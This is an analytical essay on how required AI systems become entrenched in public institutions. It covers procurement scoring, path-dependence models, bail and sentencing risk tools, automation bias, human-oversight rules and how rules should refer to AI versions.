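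The city's records also change. Officials used to write down why they preferred a bid and what they saw on site visits. They stop because the system takes only structured data, and after some years the archive holds little beyond the system's own inputs and outputs. The city then tests any replacement against that archive. Suppose the old system wrongly passes or fails 10% of bids, while a rival gets only 5% wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, the two will disagree on 14% of bids. Because the test treats the old results as correct, the rival will seem to have an error rate of 14% and the old system will seem to have none. Albania could have this problem if Diella's planned virtual files become the only complete record of which firms are fit to bid.

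### Formal and functional entrenchment

The council may have set the two-thirds requirement for amending the ordinance on purpose. If it has thirty members, sixteen votes were enough to create the scoring stage, but eleven members can now keep it even if the other nineteen want it gone. Pierson, drawing on the political scientist Terry Moe, explains that politicians do this because they expect their rivals to hold power at some point. They make their own arrangements hard to reverse, even if that means giving up control over them too.

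The hurdle for removing the stage is the same in the tenth year as on the first day, but by then more councillors have a reason to use it to block removal. The supplier, the staff and the successful bidders need to persuade only eleven of them.

American law limits this tactic. Legislatures may not pass an unrepealable statute or protect a statute with a supermajority rule, although judges and scholars have been inconsistent about where the prohibition ends (Levinson and Sachs, *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, 2015). Supporters of a required AI stage would therefore probably have to write it into a constitution, or into a city or company charter with its own amendment procedure.

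Politicians can often get the same result without any special rule. Levinson and Sachs call this *functional* entrenchment, as opposed to *formal* entrenchment through the rules on elections, repeal and amendment. Their best-known example is Social Security, the American public pension. No legal barrier protects it from repeal, but it gave many people a reason to defend it and the political strength to do so. President Franklin Roosevelt intended this, and boasted that "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program".

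A government can also weaken its opponents, as Wisconsin's Republican legislature did in 2011 when it sharply curtailed collective bargaining by public-sector unions, which generally support Democrats. It can change who takes part in politics. Levinson and Sachs imagine a coalition that drives polluting firms abroad so that they no longer lobby against its environmental laws. Or it can transfer decisions to a body that its opponents will find hard to influence.

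The city can do all of this with its bid scoring. If the criteria favour large firms, the scheme's defenders grow richer, and small firms that give up bidding eventually stop complaining to the council. If the council hands the criteria to a regional standards body, the next council can't change them alone. Levinson and Sachs mostly describe deliberate strategies, but a city could end up in the same position without anyone planning it.

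They also admit that entrenchment is hard to define narrowly. Most successful policies win supporters, and if that alone made a policy entrenched, the word would cover much of ordinary democratic politics. For the city, a better test is whether people who earn nothing from the scoring would still choose to keep it.

### Arthur's model of competing technologies

When many cities choose between the same systems, each city's choice also affects the others. Pierson illustrates the general process with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. If the first ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from one half to two thirds. Once the urn holds a thousand balls, one more hardly matters. The proportion of red balls eventually settles, but nobody can predict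 the final value because it depends so heavily on the first few draws.

The economist W. Brian Arthur built a model in which people choose between technologies instead of drawing balls. He published it in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), having described it earlier in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983). Two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters, who arrive one at a time in random order. Half are type R, who naturally prefer A, and half are type S, who naturally prefer B. Both types also gain more from a technology that more people have already adopted, because it improves with use. In the table, n_A and n_B are the numbers of previous adopters of A and B.

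| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| Type S | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

Here a_R is greater than b_R, b_S is greater than a_S, and r and s are positive. An R adopter gives up A when B is worth more, that is, when b_R + r·n_B > a_R + r·n_A. Rearranged, the condition is

n_B − n_A > (a_R − b_R)/r.

Suppose that a_R = 10, b_R = 6 and r = 0.1. The threshold is 4/0.1 = 40, so R adopters choose B once it leads by more than 40. If 100 cities have chosen A and 141 have chosen B, the next R city would get 10 + 10 = 20 from A and 6 + 14.1 = 20.1 from B, so it chooses B, although it would have preferred A if no other city had chosen yet.

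The matching condition for S adopters is n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S)/s. If a_S = 5, b_S = 8 and s = 0.1, they switch to A once A has over 30 more adopters than B.

While the lead stays between these two thresholds, each type chooses the technology it prefers, so each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower the lead by one. Once the lead crosses either threshold, both types choose the same technology and the lead can only grow. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an appendix to a paper on simulation models, describes each threshold as a point of no return.

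With these numbers, A wins about 57% of the time, because S adopters give up their preference sooner than R adopters do, and the contest takes about 1,200 adoptions on average. The two types' natural preferences are worth an average of 7.5 if everyone ends up with A (the mean of 10 and 5) and 7 if everyone ends up with B. The slightly worse technology therefore wins 43% of the time, even though every adopter chose sensibly. But the loss is only half a point per adopter, and a large loss would require further assumptions.

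It also shows why the timing of an intervention matters. When B leads by 60, a subsidy of just over 2 points will persuade an R adopter to choose A. When B leads by 100, the subsidy must exceed 6 points. According to Arthur's working paper, a government that wants to keep both technologies in use faces an awkward choice, because a small subsidy to the one that has fallen behind achieves nothing and a large one can drive out the leader.

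The model simplifies a good deal by assuming that adopters can't wait, that they ignore what later adopters will do, and that nobody can use prices to win them over. Arthur also notes that both technologies can survive if the gains from wider adoption level off. Shared standards become more useful as they spread. A railway benefits when more of the lines it connects to use the same track gauge, as *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry on economic history, notes. But an AI system that scores bids might gain much less from its hundredth city than from its second, particularly if each city has its own rules. In that case, several suppliers could share the market indefinitely, and a city could still be stuck with the one it had chosen.

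### When replacement stops paying

Arthur's adopters choose once and keep what they have, but an agency that already uses a system has to decide whether to replace it. Suppose, using invented figures and ignoring interest, that a better system would be worth €2 million a year to the agency, and that the agency counts five years of benefits, or €10 million. Switching costs €4 million at the start and €1.5 million more each year, as staff, software and other organisations adapt to the old system.

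| Years since adoption | Cost of switching (€m) | Benefit over the next five years (€m) | Net gain (€m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 10 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 10 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 11.5 | 10 | −1.5 |

After four years the agency would only break even by switching to the rival, and after that it would lose money, even though the rival's advantage has not changed since the first day.

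The result changes if the rival's advantage grows. If it grows by €200,000 a year, the five-year benefit rises by €1 million with each year of waiting. The cost of replacement rises by €1.5 million, so replacement still stops paying for itself, but only after twelve years. If the advantage grows by €300,000 a year, benefit and cost rise equally and the net gain stays at €6 million. If it grows any faster, the net gain rises with each year of waiting.

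The incentive to switch depends on how much better a rival is than the system already in place, so rapid progress in AI doesn't loosen the lock-in if the agency's own supplier improves just as quickly. The agency can also be tempted to wait for a better rival next year, while leaving keeps getting harder. But AI tools may make switching easier by converting old data and rewriting the software that connects systems, though they would help much less with amending twenty documents that belong to other people.

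The example also assumes that the agency keeps the savings. Lewis notes that American budgeting rules often prevent this. If the €2 million a year goes back to the treasury while the agency pays to switch, its managers have no financial reason to do so, even on the first day.

### Why politics strengthens these effects

Pierson argues that choices of this kind are usually harder to reverse in politics than in business. A firm that keeps a bad system may lose customers to a competitor with a better one, a pressure that a tax office doesn't face. A firm can also see from its profits that something is wrong, whereas a public body pursues several goals at once and often can't tell which part of a long procedure caused a bad result. If a road fails six years after the city awarded the contract, the cause could be the scoring, the builder, the inspections or the weather. Pierson adds that people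 in these conditions tend to absorb information that fits what they already believe and filter out the rest.

Politicians also have a short horizon. A switch costs money at once, while most of the benefit comes later and may go to a successor. In the example, a minister who faces an election in two years might count only two years of benefits, worth €4 million. The switch costs €4 million on the first day and more after that, so for this minister it never pays. Pierson writes that in 1981 David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, dismissed the idea of tackling Social Security's long-term finances because he did not want to spend political capital on somebody else's problem in 2010.

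A required stage can become even harder to remove if it gives people authority, because they can rewrite the rules to keep that authority. If the officials who run the scoring also advise the council on procurement law, they can try to give the score a little more weight each time the law is revised.

But Pierson acknowledges that governments have an advantage over markets because they can order everyone to change at the same time. He cites Britain's adoption of the metric system. If each of forty towns uses an inferior scoring system only because the other thirty-nine do, a national government can set a date for all of them to switch. Pierson cautions that metrication was a fairly easy case because the main difficulty was coordination. Even with a common date, each town would still have to retrain staff and rebuild connections.

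Pierson's article relies more on argument than on measurement. Part of its evidence comes from the political scientist Theda Skocpol, who tracked 58 American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled a large share of the population, usually more than 1%. Of the 40 founded before 1900, ten were still above that threshold a century or more later, which is a long time for an organisation to last. The other 30 had fallen below it, though some remained large, so a strong tendency to persist does not amount to permanence.

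### How often is lock-in a mistake?

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis argue in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that harmful lock-in is much rarer than writers on the subject suggest. They think the phrase "path dependence" is used for three claims of very different strength. In first-degree path dependence, the weakest, an early choice lasts but does no harm, as when someone always parts their hair on the left because they happened to start that way. In second-degree path dependence, a choice turns out badly for reasons nobody could have known at the time. Only third-degree path dependence is an avoidable error, in which people fail to take a better option even though someone knew, or could have found out, that it was worth the effort and expense.

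By this standard, the agency in the example makes no mistake by keeping its system in year six, because switching would then cost €13 million and bring in €10 million. If there was a mistake, it came earlier, when the agency knew about the rival and could still have gained by switching.

Liebowitz and Margolis also doubt that such errors survive for long in a market, because somebody can usually make money by correcting them. The owner of a better technology can offer early adopters a discount and recover the money from later ones. They rework one of Arthur's numerical examples as a contest between two sites for 100 firms. The landowner at the worse site could profitably spend up to 1,450 on attracting firms, but the landowner at the better site could spend up to 2,090 and outbid them. The worse option wins only if the people who know about the better one pass up this profit.

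Liebowitz and Margolis also contest the standard historical examples. Arthur's working paper presents the QWERTY keyboard as a plainly inefficient design that survived, and other writers say the same of the VHS video format, which they claim beat a better one, Betamax. Liebowitz and Margolis call the keyboard case highly problematic and dispute the video case. In their account, Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS outsold it within months of going on sale there in 1977, largely because VHS machines could record for longer. If that history is right, buyers chose the format that suited them better, and Betamax's early lead did not protect it.

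Pierson sees considerable merit in the argument about markets but argues that it doesn't carry over to political institutions. Nobody can patent a better constitution or raise venture capital to build one. The benefits of a good institution are spread across a whole society, so no investor can collect enough to pay for the change. Investors can profit from foresight in financial markets only where institutions such as property rights already exist. He also defends studying errors that nobody could have avoided, because they help explain why a society ended up where it did, even if they may offer policymakers little guidance.

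The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of lock-in. Liebowitz and Margolis have a good case where a city is tied to a supplier. In year two of the agency example, a switch would create a net gain of €3 million, and a rival firm that wanted the contract could offer to pay for part of the move. Such a firm may well appear if the tender is open and the agency can hand over its data. But if the best thing for the city were to remove the AI stage and return to three officials with a scoring sheet, nobody would earn a licence fee from the change, so nobody would have a commercial reason to pay for a campaign for it. Unions or small bidders might campaign for it, but each would rather leave the work to the others.

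A recent case in Finland gives some support to Pierson's doubts about learning in public bodies. Devdiscourse's *When AI doesn't work, why do governments still deploy it?* (2026) summarises an ethnographic study, published in *Big Data & Society*, of an agency that was developing a chatbot for its claims specialists. The tool was meant to find and summarise the right internal guidance from a large and often-revised collection. Through five major rounds of experiments, it gave unreliable and incomplete answers and sometimes seemed to make things up. The agency still took it to the pilot stage.

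The researchers identified nine kinds of justification that kept the project going. Some concerned the tool's promised benefits, such as faster work, lower costs and equal treatment of claimants. Others concerned the way the team worked, so that a failed test counted as evidence of healthy experimentation. The team also presented generative AI as something public bodies would have to adopt sooner or later. People sometimes blamed the failures on users who had misunderstood the tool or expected too much of it. As the project gained support, the agency paid less attention to other technical solutions.

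The case doesn't prove that the agency chose badly, because persisting with a weak prototype can be reasonable when the underlying models improve every few months. One agency also can't show how common this behaviour is. No rule is reported to have required the tool, and few contracts, records or outside users could have depended on it at the pilot stage. Staff were already treating it as the way forward before most of the costs in the city example had time to build up.

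## Do people who must consult an AI system still decide for themselves?

The Finnish agency stood by its chatbot, although no reported rule required it to. In the United States, by contrast, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail and Virginia built one into its sentencing guidelines, yet judges in both states rejected roughly half of the tool's recommendations for leniency. The recommendations still changed many decisions. How far people defer seems to depend on the consequences of refusing and whom they answer to. A person who refuses often may still be bad at spotting the system's mistakes.

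### Kentucky's bail judges

A judge who decides bail sets the terms on which an arrested person can leave jail before trial. If the judge requires money the person does not have, the person stays in jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky man arrested in 2018 who could not pay $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

Kentucky's tool was a checklist of twelve questions. A court employee asked them and added up the points, for a total between 0 and 24. A pending case added 7 points. A prior failure to appear in court, a misdemeanour record and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added 2 each. A defendant with all four had 13 points, the top of the "moderate" band. A past felony conviction added 1 more point, which put the same defendant in the "high" band. Judges heard only the band, over the phone, and decided within minutes.

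Until June 2011 the employee could leave the risk level out of the call. A new law, House Bill 463, then made it compulsory to include and recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. This created a very mild duty to follow or explain, because a judge who disagreed had to give a reason but needed only a couple of words, such as "flight risk".

The legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied the law in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using records of more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and the change faded over the following years as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. In a brief, Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac (2018) report that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 4 percentage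 points, when it would have risen by 37 if judges had followed every recommendation.

House Bill 463 ran to about 150 pages, so comparing the years before and after it can't isolate the recommendation's effect. High-risk defendants got no recommendation before or after the law, so the economist Alex Albright used them to show what would have happened without one. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025), she compared them with low- and moderate-risk defendants across about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, when the scoring itself stayed the same. She left out offences for which police also had to stop making arrests under the law. Before the law, judges let about 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants go without money bail. The law raised that share by 15 percentage points, or about half.

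She also compared defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it, who had nearly the same score. Before the law took effect, those just below were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail, partly because "moderate" sounds better than "high". Afterwards the gap was 12.7 points. Among defendants just above the cut-off, 16% avoided money bail, so the extra 6.2 points are an increase of about 40% relative to that rate.

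Some judges may have started hearing the risk level only when the law required it, which could also have affected their decisions. Albright estimates that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases, and after adjusting for the rest, she puts the effect of the recommendation at 30–40% for borderline defendants. She also checked cases in which the defendant faced a minor charge and had no risk factors, so a "low" rating gave the judge no new information. Leniency rose by about 15 points in these cases too.

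Albright's 15 points and the brief's 4 points are compatible. She counted demands for money, while the brief counted people who were released, and many defendants who are asked for money pay it. Her data also end two years after the law, so they miss much of the period in which Stevenson saw the effect fade.

The same scores could have led to different recommendations. Kentucky set the cutoff at 14 points, which covered 90% of defendants. Albright calculates that a cutoff of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. A cutoff of 2 would have pushed judges towards more money bail, using the same predictions. Whoever chooses the cutoff is setting policy, even if the tool's accuracy gets most of the attention.

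In an earlier draft of the paper, Albright (2024) found that the recommendation also raised leniency more for white defendants (17.5 points) than for Black defendants (9.4 points). Before the law, judges had treated the two groups about equally at the same risk level. Most of the gap came from differences between judges. Fewer than 5% of defendants are Black in more than half of Kentucky's counties, but more than 30% are Black in a handful. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. When Albright allowed each judge to respond differently, the racial gap in the effect shrank by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Stevenson had likewise found no change in racial disparities after allowing for regional trends. Whatever the judges' reasons, a Black defendant in a county whose judges ignored the recommendation was still worse off than a white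 defendant with the same score elsewhere.

### What a duty to explain does to a decision

The recommendation affected even judges who already knew the risk level, so it probably did more than pass on information. Albright attributes the effect to a change in who gets blamed. If someone released without bail commits a new crime, the judge can blame the legislature. Nearly all the mistakes that hurt a judge are lenient ones, because nobody finds out whether a person kept in jail would have behaved well.

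In her model, a judge asks for money when doing so carries the smaller expected cost:

P(detained) × cost of detaining < P(misconduct) × cost of misconduct.

The judge's reputation suffers both when a defendant is detained and when a released defendant commits misconduct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the defendants asked for money stay in jail, that detaining someone does 2 units of damage, and that misconduct by a released defendant does 10. Asking for money then does 0.5 × 2 = 1 unit of damage on average, and not asking does 10 units times the chance of misconduct. The judge will not ask for money if that chance is below 10%.

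Suppose judges must also write out their reasons whenever they depart from the system, and that the writing and the attention it attracts together count as a burden of 0.5.

| What the system recommends | When the judge must give reasons | Judge forgoes money bail if the chance of misconduct is below |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Never | 10% |
| No money bail | Only when departing | 15% |
| Money bail | Only when departing | 5% |
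| Either | Always | 10% |

A defendant with an 8% chance of misconduct goes free under the second row and faces money bail under the third, although the judge has the same information about the case and the same values in both. If judges must give reasons for every decision, the extra burden applies to both options and cancels out. The blame effect is additional. If following a lenient recommendation halves the harm that misconduct would do to the judge, the threshold in the second row rises from 15% to 30%.

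In Kentucky, giving the explanation took almost no effort, so the shift in decisions there probably came from concern about blame. Elsewhere, departing from a risk assessment can have serious consequences. Albright cites a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed someone. The calls came partly because the bail had not matched the risk assessment.

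A rule that requires written reasons only from people who depart from an AI system's recommendation rests on the assumption that the system is right unless someone shows otherwise, though the officials who draft such rules rarely say so. Written reasons give an appeal court something to review, and they may discourage departures based on prejudice or a bad mood, but that argument applies equally to decisions that follow the system.

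### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines so that more low-risk nonviolent offenders would avoid jail or prison and high-risk sex offenders could get longer sentences. Judges kept the final say. In a working paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared offenders just above and below the cut-offs. Nonviolent offenders who barely qualified for a recommendation of diversion (a sentence without jail or prison) were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

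Judges paid attention to the scores, but they diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion, and they seemed to use the scores less over time. Imprisonment of nonviolent offenders did not fall overall, because longer terms for those with high scores offset shorter terms for those with low scores. Stevenson and Doleac also found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. *Judging Risk*, which combined Virginia sentencing data with a survey of judges, likewise found that use of the tool varied widely and that judges were divided about it.

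Judges tended to depart from the tool's recommendations in ways that favored young defendants. Young people reoffend more, so age weighs heavily in the score, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that if judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of imprisonment would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to that of older defendants. It actually rose by 4 points. In the 2024 version of their paper, they interpret such departures as a sign that judges were pursuing goals other than those the tool was designed to serve. A judge who spares a nineteen-year-old with a high score may agree with the prediction and still think prison is wrong for someone that age.

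Judges' discretion also helped widen racial disparities in some courts. Statewide, the study found no evidence that disparities had grown, though it could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence length for Black defendants. Disparities did grow in the courts that responded most to the scores, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient to white defendants with the same score.

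The sex-offender tool could only authorise longer sentences, yet sentences for sex offenders fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score politically protected judges who wanted to be lenient. They did not prove this, but Albright arrived at the same idea when studying a different kind of decision.

### Officials with less room to refuse

Kentucky's judges are elected, and no superior can tell them how to rule on a particular defendant. US immigration officers have less independence. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a risk tool to recommend whether to detain people, and its officers almost never overrode a recommendation to detain, according to *Risk Assessment as Policy*. The article identifies no criminal court where judges have deferred this much, and suggests that the officers' lack of independence may explain the difference. Albright, citing research by the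 legal scholar David Hausman, reports that ICE's release rate fell by half after the agency removed the tool's release recommendations. ICE changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so the drop can't all be attributed to removing the recommendations. Still, if officers almost never override the tool, an agency can change its detention policy by editing the software, without announcing the change.

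Low-ranking staff don't always follow an AI system's advice. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji et al., 2025) cites a large pilot in which some caseworkers, chosen at random, received a tool's suggestion of the best employment programme for each jobseeker. They largely ignored it. The paper notes that front-line staff who disagree with a reform's aims may disregard the information it gives them. This is easier when nobody is checking, so the difference between the caseworkers and the ICE officers may lie in how closely their superiors watched them, although neither study tested this.

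### What Chinese judges have to do

The press has often presented China's courts as the place where AI has come closest to taking over from people. In July 2022 the South China Morning Post reported, in *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, that judges had to consult AI on every case and explain in writing any rejection of its recommendation. The report drew on an article by the head of the Supreme People's Court's information centre.

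The published national rules are narrower. The Supreme People's Court's guiding opinions of July 2020 on similar cases require judges to search for earlier judgments in four situations: when a case goes to a judges' meeting or the court's adjudication committee, when clear or uniform rules are lacking, when a court president or division head demands a search, and when a search is needed for some other reason. If the search turns up a "guiding case", one of a small set selected by the Supreme People's Court, the judge should normally follow it. If a party relies on a guiding case, the judge must respond in the judgment. In 2024 the Supreme People's Court widened the duty to search by telling judges to consult its new case database when they hear cases. These rules make judges answer for how they treat earlier decisions by human judges, but not for rejecting software.

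The court's December 2022 opinion on AI is more explicit. AI may not decide cases in place of judges, its results are only for reference, and judges remain responsible. Users may choose whether to use the AI functions and may stop at any time, so on paper the opinion is weaker than Kentucky's law.

The same opinion, however, encourages courts to use AI for managing judges, including through warnings when a judgment deviates from the pattern in similar cases. Some local courts, including some in Jiangsu province, had already built such systems. A judge can ignore a warning that appears only on their own screen, but has a reason to avoid triggering one that also reaches a division head who assesses their work. In that case, the right to switch off the AI functions doesn't help the judge much, because the supervisor is the one using them.

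Suppose sentences for a certain kind of theft average twelve months, and the system flags anything below nine months or above fifteen. A judge who thinks eight months is right may write nine to avoid having to discuss the flag, and the database then records nine. After a few years of this, the range is narrower, and a system that sets its limits from recent judgments will start flagging sentences that used to be ordinary. The old average has become harder to move, even though no judge has broken a rule or accepted a recommendation.

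The newspaper's claim therefore goes beyond the published national rules, but it could still be true of particular courts. A programmer can add a compulsory text box to a case-management system without any rule to back it, as with the score field on the imaginary procurement platform. Chinese courts don't publish how often judges receive warnings or how they respond, so outsiders can't measure how much the warnings matter.

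### Wrong advice and fading skills

Bail judges and caseworkers mostly received a label or a suggestion. Language models also give fluent explanations, and recent experiments suggest that people find these hard to resist even when the explanation is wrong.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases, with advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI critically. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. That half scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the other half, so the course evidently didn't fully protect them from bad advice.

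Shaw and Nave tested more than 1,300 people on reasoning puzzles in *Thinking – Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). Participants could consult an AI assistant, and the researchers controlled whether its answer was right. Accuracy was 25 points higher than that of people working alone when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Rewards and feedback on the answers reduced the loss of accuracy from wrong advice but did not eliminate it.

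These studies used written cases and puzzles, so no real patients were at risk. The participants also had little reason to reject the advice, whereas the Virginia judges had firm views about young offenders, supported by decades of legal tradition. People probably defer more on difficult questions of fact than on questions where they already know what they want. That would fit both sets of results, but nobody has tested it directly in an institution that requires the advice.

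Advice can also help people think. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found signs in notes from workers' discussions that an algorithm had shifted their attention to information that complemented its score. The paper's simulations suggest that workers and the algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone.

Whether such a partnership lasts depends on the humans keeping their skills. The best-known evidence that they may not comes from four Polish endoscopy centres, which began using AI in late 2021 to spot polyps during colonoscopies. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4%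 of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. The doctors were experienced, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A fall of six points in three months is alarming if the cause is lost skill, but the study can't establish that, because it was observational and had no comparison centres that went without AI. The workload also rose, from 795 examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second (including those done with AI), and hurried doctors miss more. When doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which is also below the 28.4% they had managed before the system arrived. Deskilling alone doesn't easily explain a lower rate even with AI's help, so patients or working conditions may have changed as well. The doctors may also have kept their ability to spot adenomas but got used to looking less hard, which practice might fix quickly.

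Officials' ability to do the work without a required AI system matters most when that system fails. A fallback procedure that hands the work to three officials assumes that they can still do it.

### Human oversight as a remedy

Governments usually respond to these worries by requiring a person to oversee the algorithm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green, examines 41 such policies. Some prohibit decisions made by software alone, some stress that officials are free to disagree with it, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that they are all flawed because they rely on people to notice when an algorithm is wrong, and the research he reviews suggests that people mostly can't do this reliably. The policies may also do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier to adopt a system that should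 have been rejected, and the person doing the checking takes the blame when it fails.

Green's point concerns the quality of refusals rather than their number, so the frequent refusals by judges in Kentucky and Virginia do not refute it. Virginia's judges refused advice because they valued mercy to the young, and this did not produce a detectable gain in public safety. Human overseers may be quite good at bringing in values that a system leaves out, and poor at catching its factual errors. It is a mistake for policymakers to rely on overseers to catch errors because they have seen them bring in such values.

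Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to show evidence that the people overseeing it can do what the policy expects of them. The public would then have a chance to review the plan. This seems right, but it would be hard for a small agency. A town council may not be able to run an experiment on its own staff, and a vendor's study from somewhere else may not apply.

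Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is meant to make human oversight of high-risk AI systems effective. Providers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, at least two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

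These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include helping judges to research and apply the law, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

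Even then, Article 14 will guarantee less than it seems to. It ensures that a person can reject the output, but it doesn't stop an employer from asking for a page of reasons each time or counting rejections in the annual appraisal. It also calls for awareness of automation bias, which is roughly what the doctors in Pakistan had been taught.

### What override rates can show

Institutions that want to prove that their people still decide usually publish how often those people override the system. A rate of zero over thousands of difficult cases, as with ICE, is a warning sign that they don't. Large differences in the rate between officials also matter, because they mean that the outcome depends on who handles the case. *Risk Assessment as Policy* reports that Virginia's judges overrode 57% of recommendations for diversion but only 27% of those against it, so they leaned towards prison.

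How often officials follow a recommendation doesn't measure how much it influences them. On Albright's figures, about 46 of every 100 low- and moderate-risk defendants in Kentucky avoided money bail after the law. Judges therefore departed from the recommendation in about 54 cases, but it still changed the outcome for 15 people, because only 31 would have avoided money bail without it. An official who always follows a system may also be uninfluenced by it, if it always recommends what the official would have done anyway. Measuring influence requires finding out what officials decide without the advice, for example by withholding it in a random sample of cases.

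The override rate also doesn't measure how good the overrides are. Suppose each case has two possible answers, one of them right, and a system gets 10 cases out of 100 wrong. A reviewer who overrides 20 cases at random will, on average, correct 2 errors and spoil 18 right answers, which leaves 26 wrong decisions. Another reviewer could also override 20 cases but catch all 10 errors and spoil 10 right answers, which would leave 10 wrong decisions, as many as with no overrides. Overriding reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are correct.

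In bail and sentencing, it is often impossible to know whether the judge or the algorithm was right, because nobody can observe what a jailed person would have done if released. Researchers can partly address this by comparing a judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate, so that a judge who is merely stricter doesn't look more accurate. But this comparison still evaluates decisions only by misconduct, so it would count the Virginia judges' leniency toward young defendants as error.

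## What happens when the system named in a rule changes or is withdrawn?

A city's override rates can be compared from one year to the next only if officials used the same AI system in both years. That was hard to guarantee in 2026, when OpenAI altered a model without changing its name and a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its newest models three days after releasing them. A rule that requires an AI system must specify a fixed version, the supplier's current version, or any system that passes a stated test. A fixed version becomes outdated or unavailable, while a reference to the current version lets the supplier change the institution's procedure without a vote. A test avoids much of this, but it gives considerable power to whoever writes and runs it.

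### One bylaw over three years

Suppose the imaginary city's housing company, whose bylaw requires an AI score before any land purchase, considers 40 plots each year, and a plot must score at least 70 out of 100 to pass. In the first year the supplier offers only version 3.2, so the wording of the bylaw makes no difference, and 22 plots pass.

In the second year, the supplier releases version 4 and announces that it will shut down version 3.2 in six months. If the bylaw names version 3.2, the city, as shareholder, has to amend it before then or the company can't lawfully buy land. If the amendment names version 4, the city will probably have to amend the bylaw again in the third year. The supplier might agree to keep version 3.2 running for a fee. The procedure then stays exactly as the city approved it, but by the third year the model is scoring plots without accounting for a new railway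 line or the latest flood maps.

If the bylaw specifies "the supplier's current version", version 4 takes over on the day of its release without any amendment. It gives more weight to flood risk, and only 15 of the 40 plots pass. The change may well be an improvement, but the company now follows a stricter flood policy that no director or shareholder voted for, and the pass mark of 70 no longer means what it did when somebody chose it. In the third year the supplier drops its product for public housing and sells only one for commercial landlords, which the bylaw now arguably requires the company to use.

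The bylaw could instead accept any system whose estimate comes within 10% of the surveyor's valuation for at least 180 of 200 past purchases. Both versions and a rival's product pass this test, so the company can switch between them without amending the bylaw. But the test doesn't cover flood risk, so whoever chooses among the passing systems decides whether the company buys on the flood plain.

The design of the test also affects which systems pass. A system that is right 88% of the time should fail a 90% test, but with 200 independent cases it has about a 23% chance of passing by luck. If the supplier may submit five such versions, each tested on a fresh set of cases, the chance that at least one passes is about 72%. A supplier that has seen the cases beforehand can do even better. By the third year the old purchases no longer resemble the current market, and somebody has to pick new ones.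 These seemingly clerical choices determine which systems the company can use, and the shareholders may never have heard of the person who makes them.

### Who makes the law when the reference moves?

Lawyers dealt with this problem long before AI, because statutes and regulations often adopt documents that somebody else writes, such as electrical codes. They call the practice *incorporation by reference*. Title 1, part 51 of the US Code of Federal Regulations allows federal agencies to use only static references, which cover the edition that the Office of the Federal Register approved and exclude later revisions. An agency that wants a newer edition has to amend its rule, so federal regulations can go on citing standards that their publishers replaced years ago.

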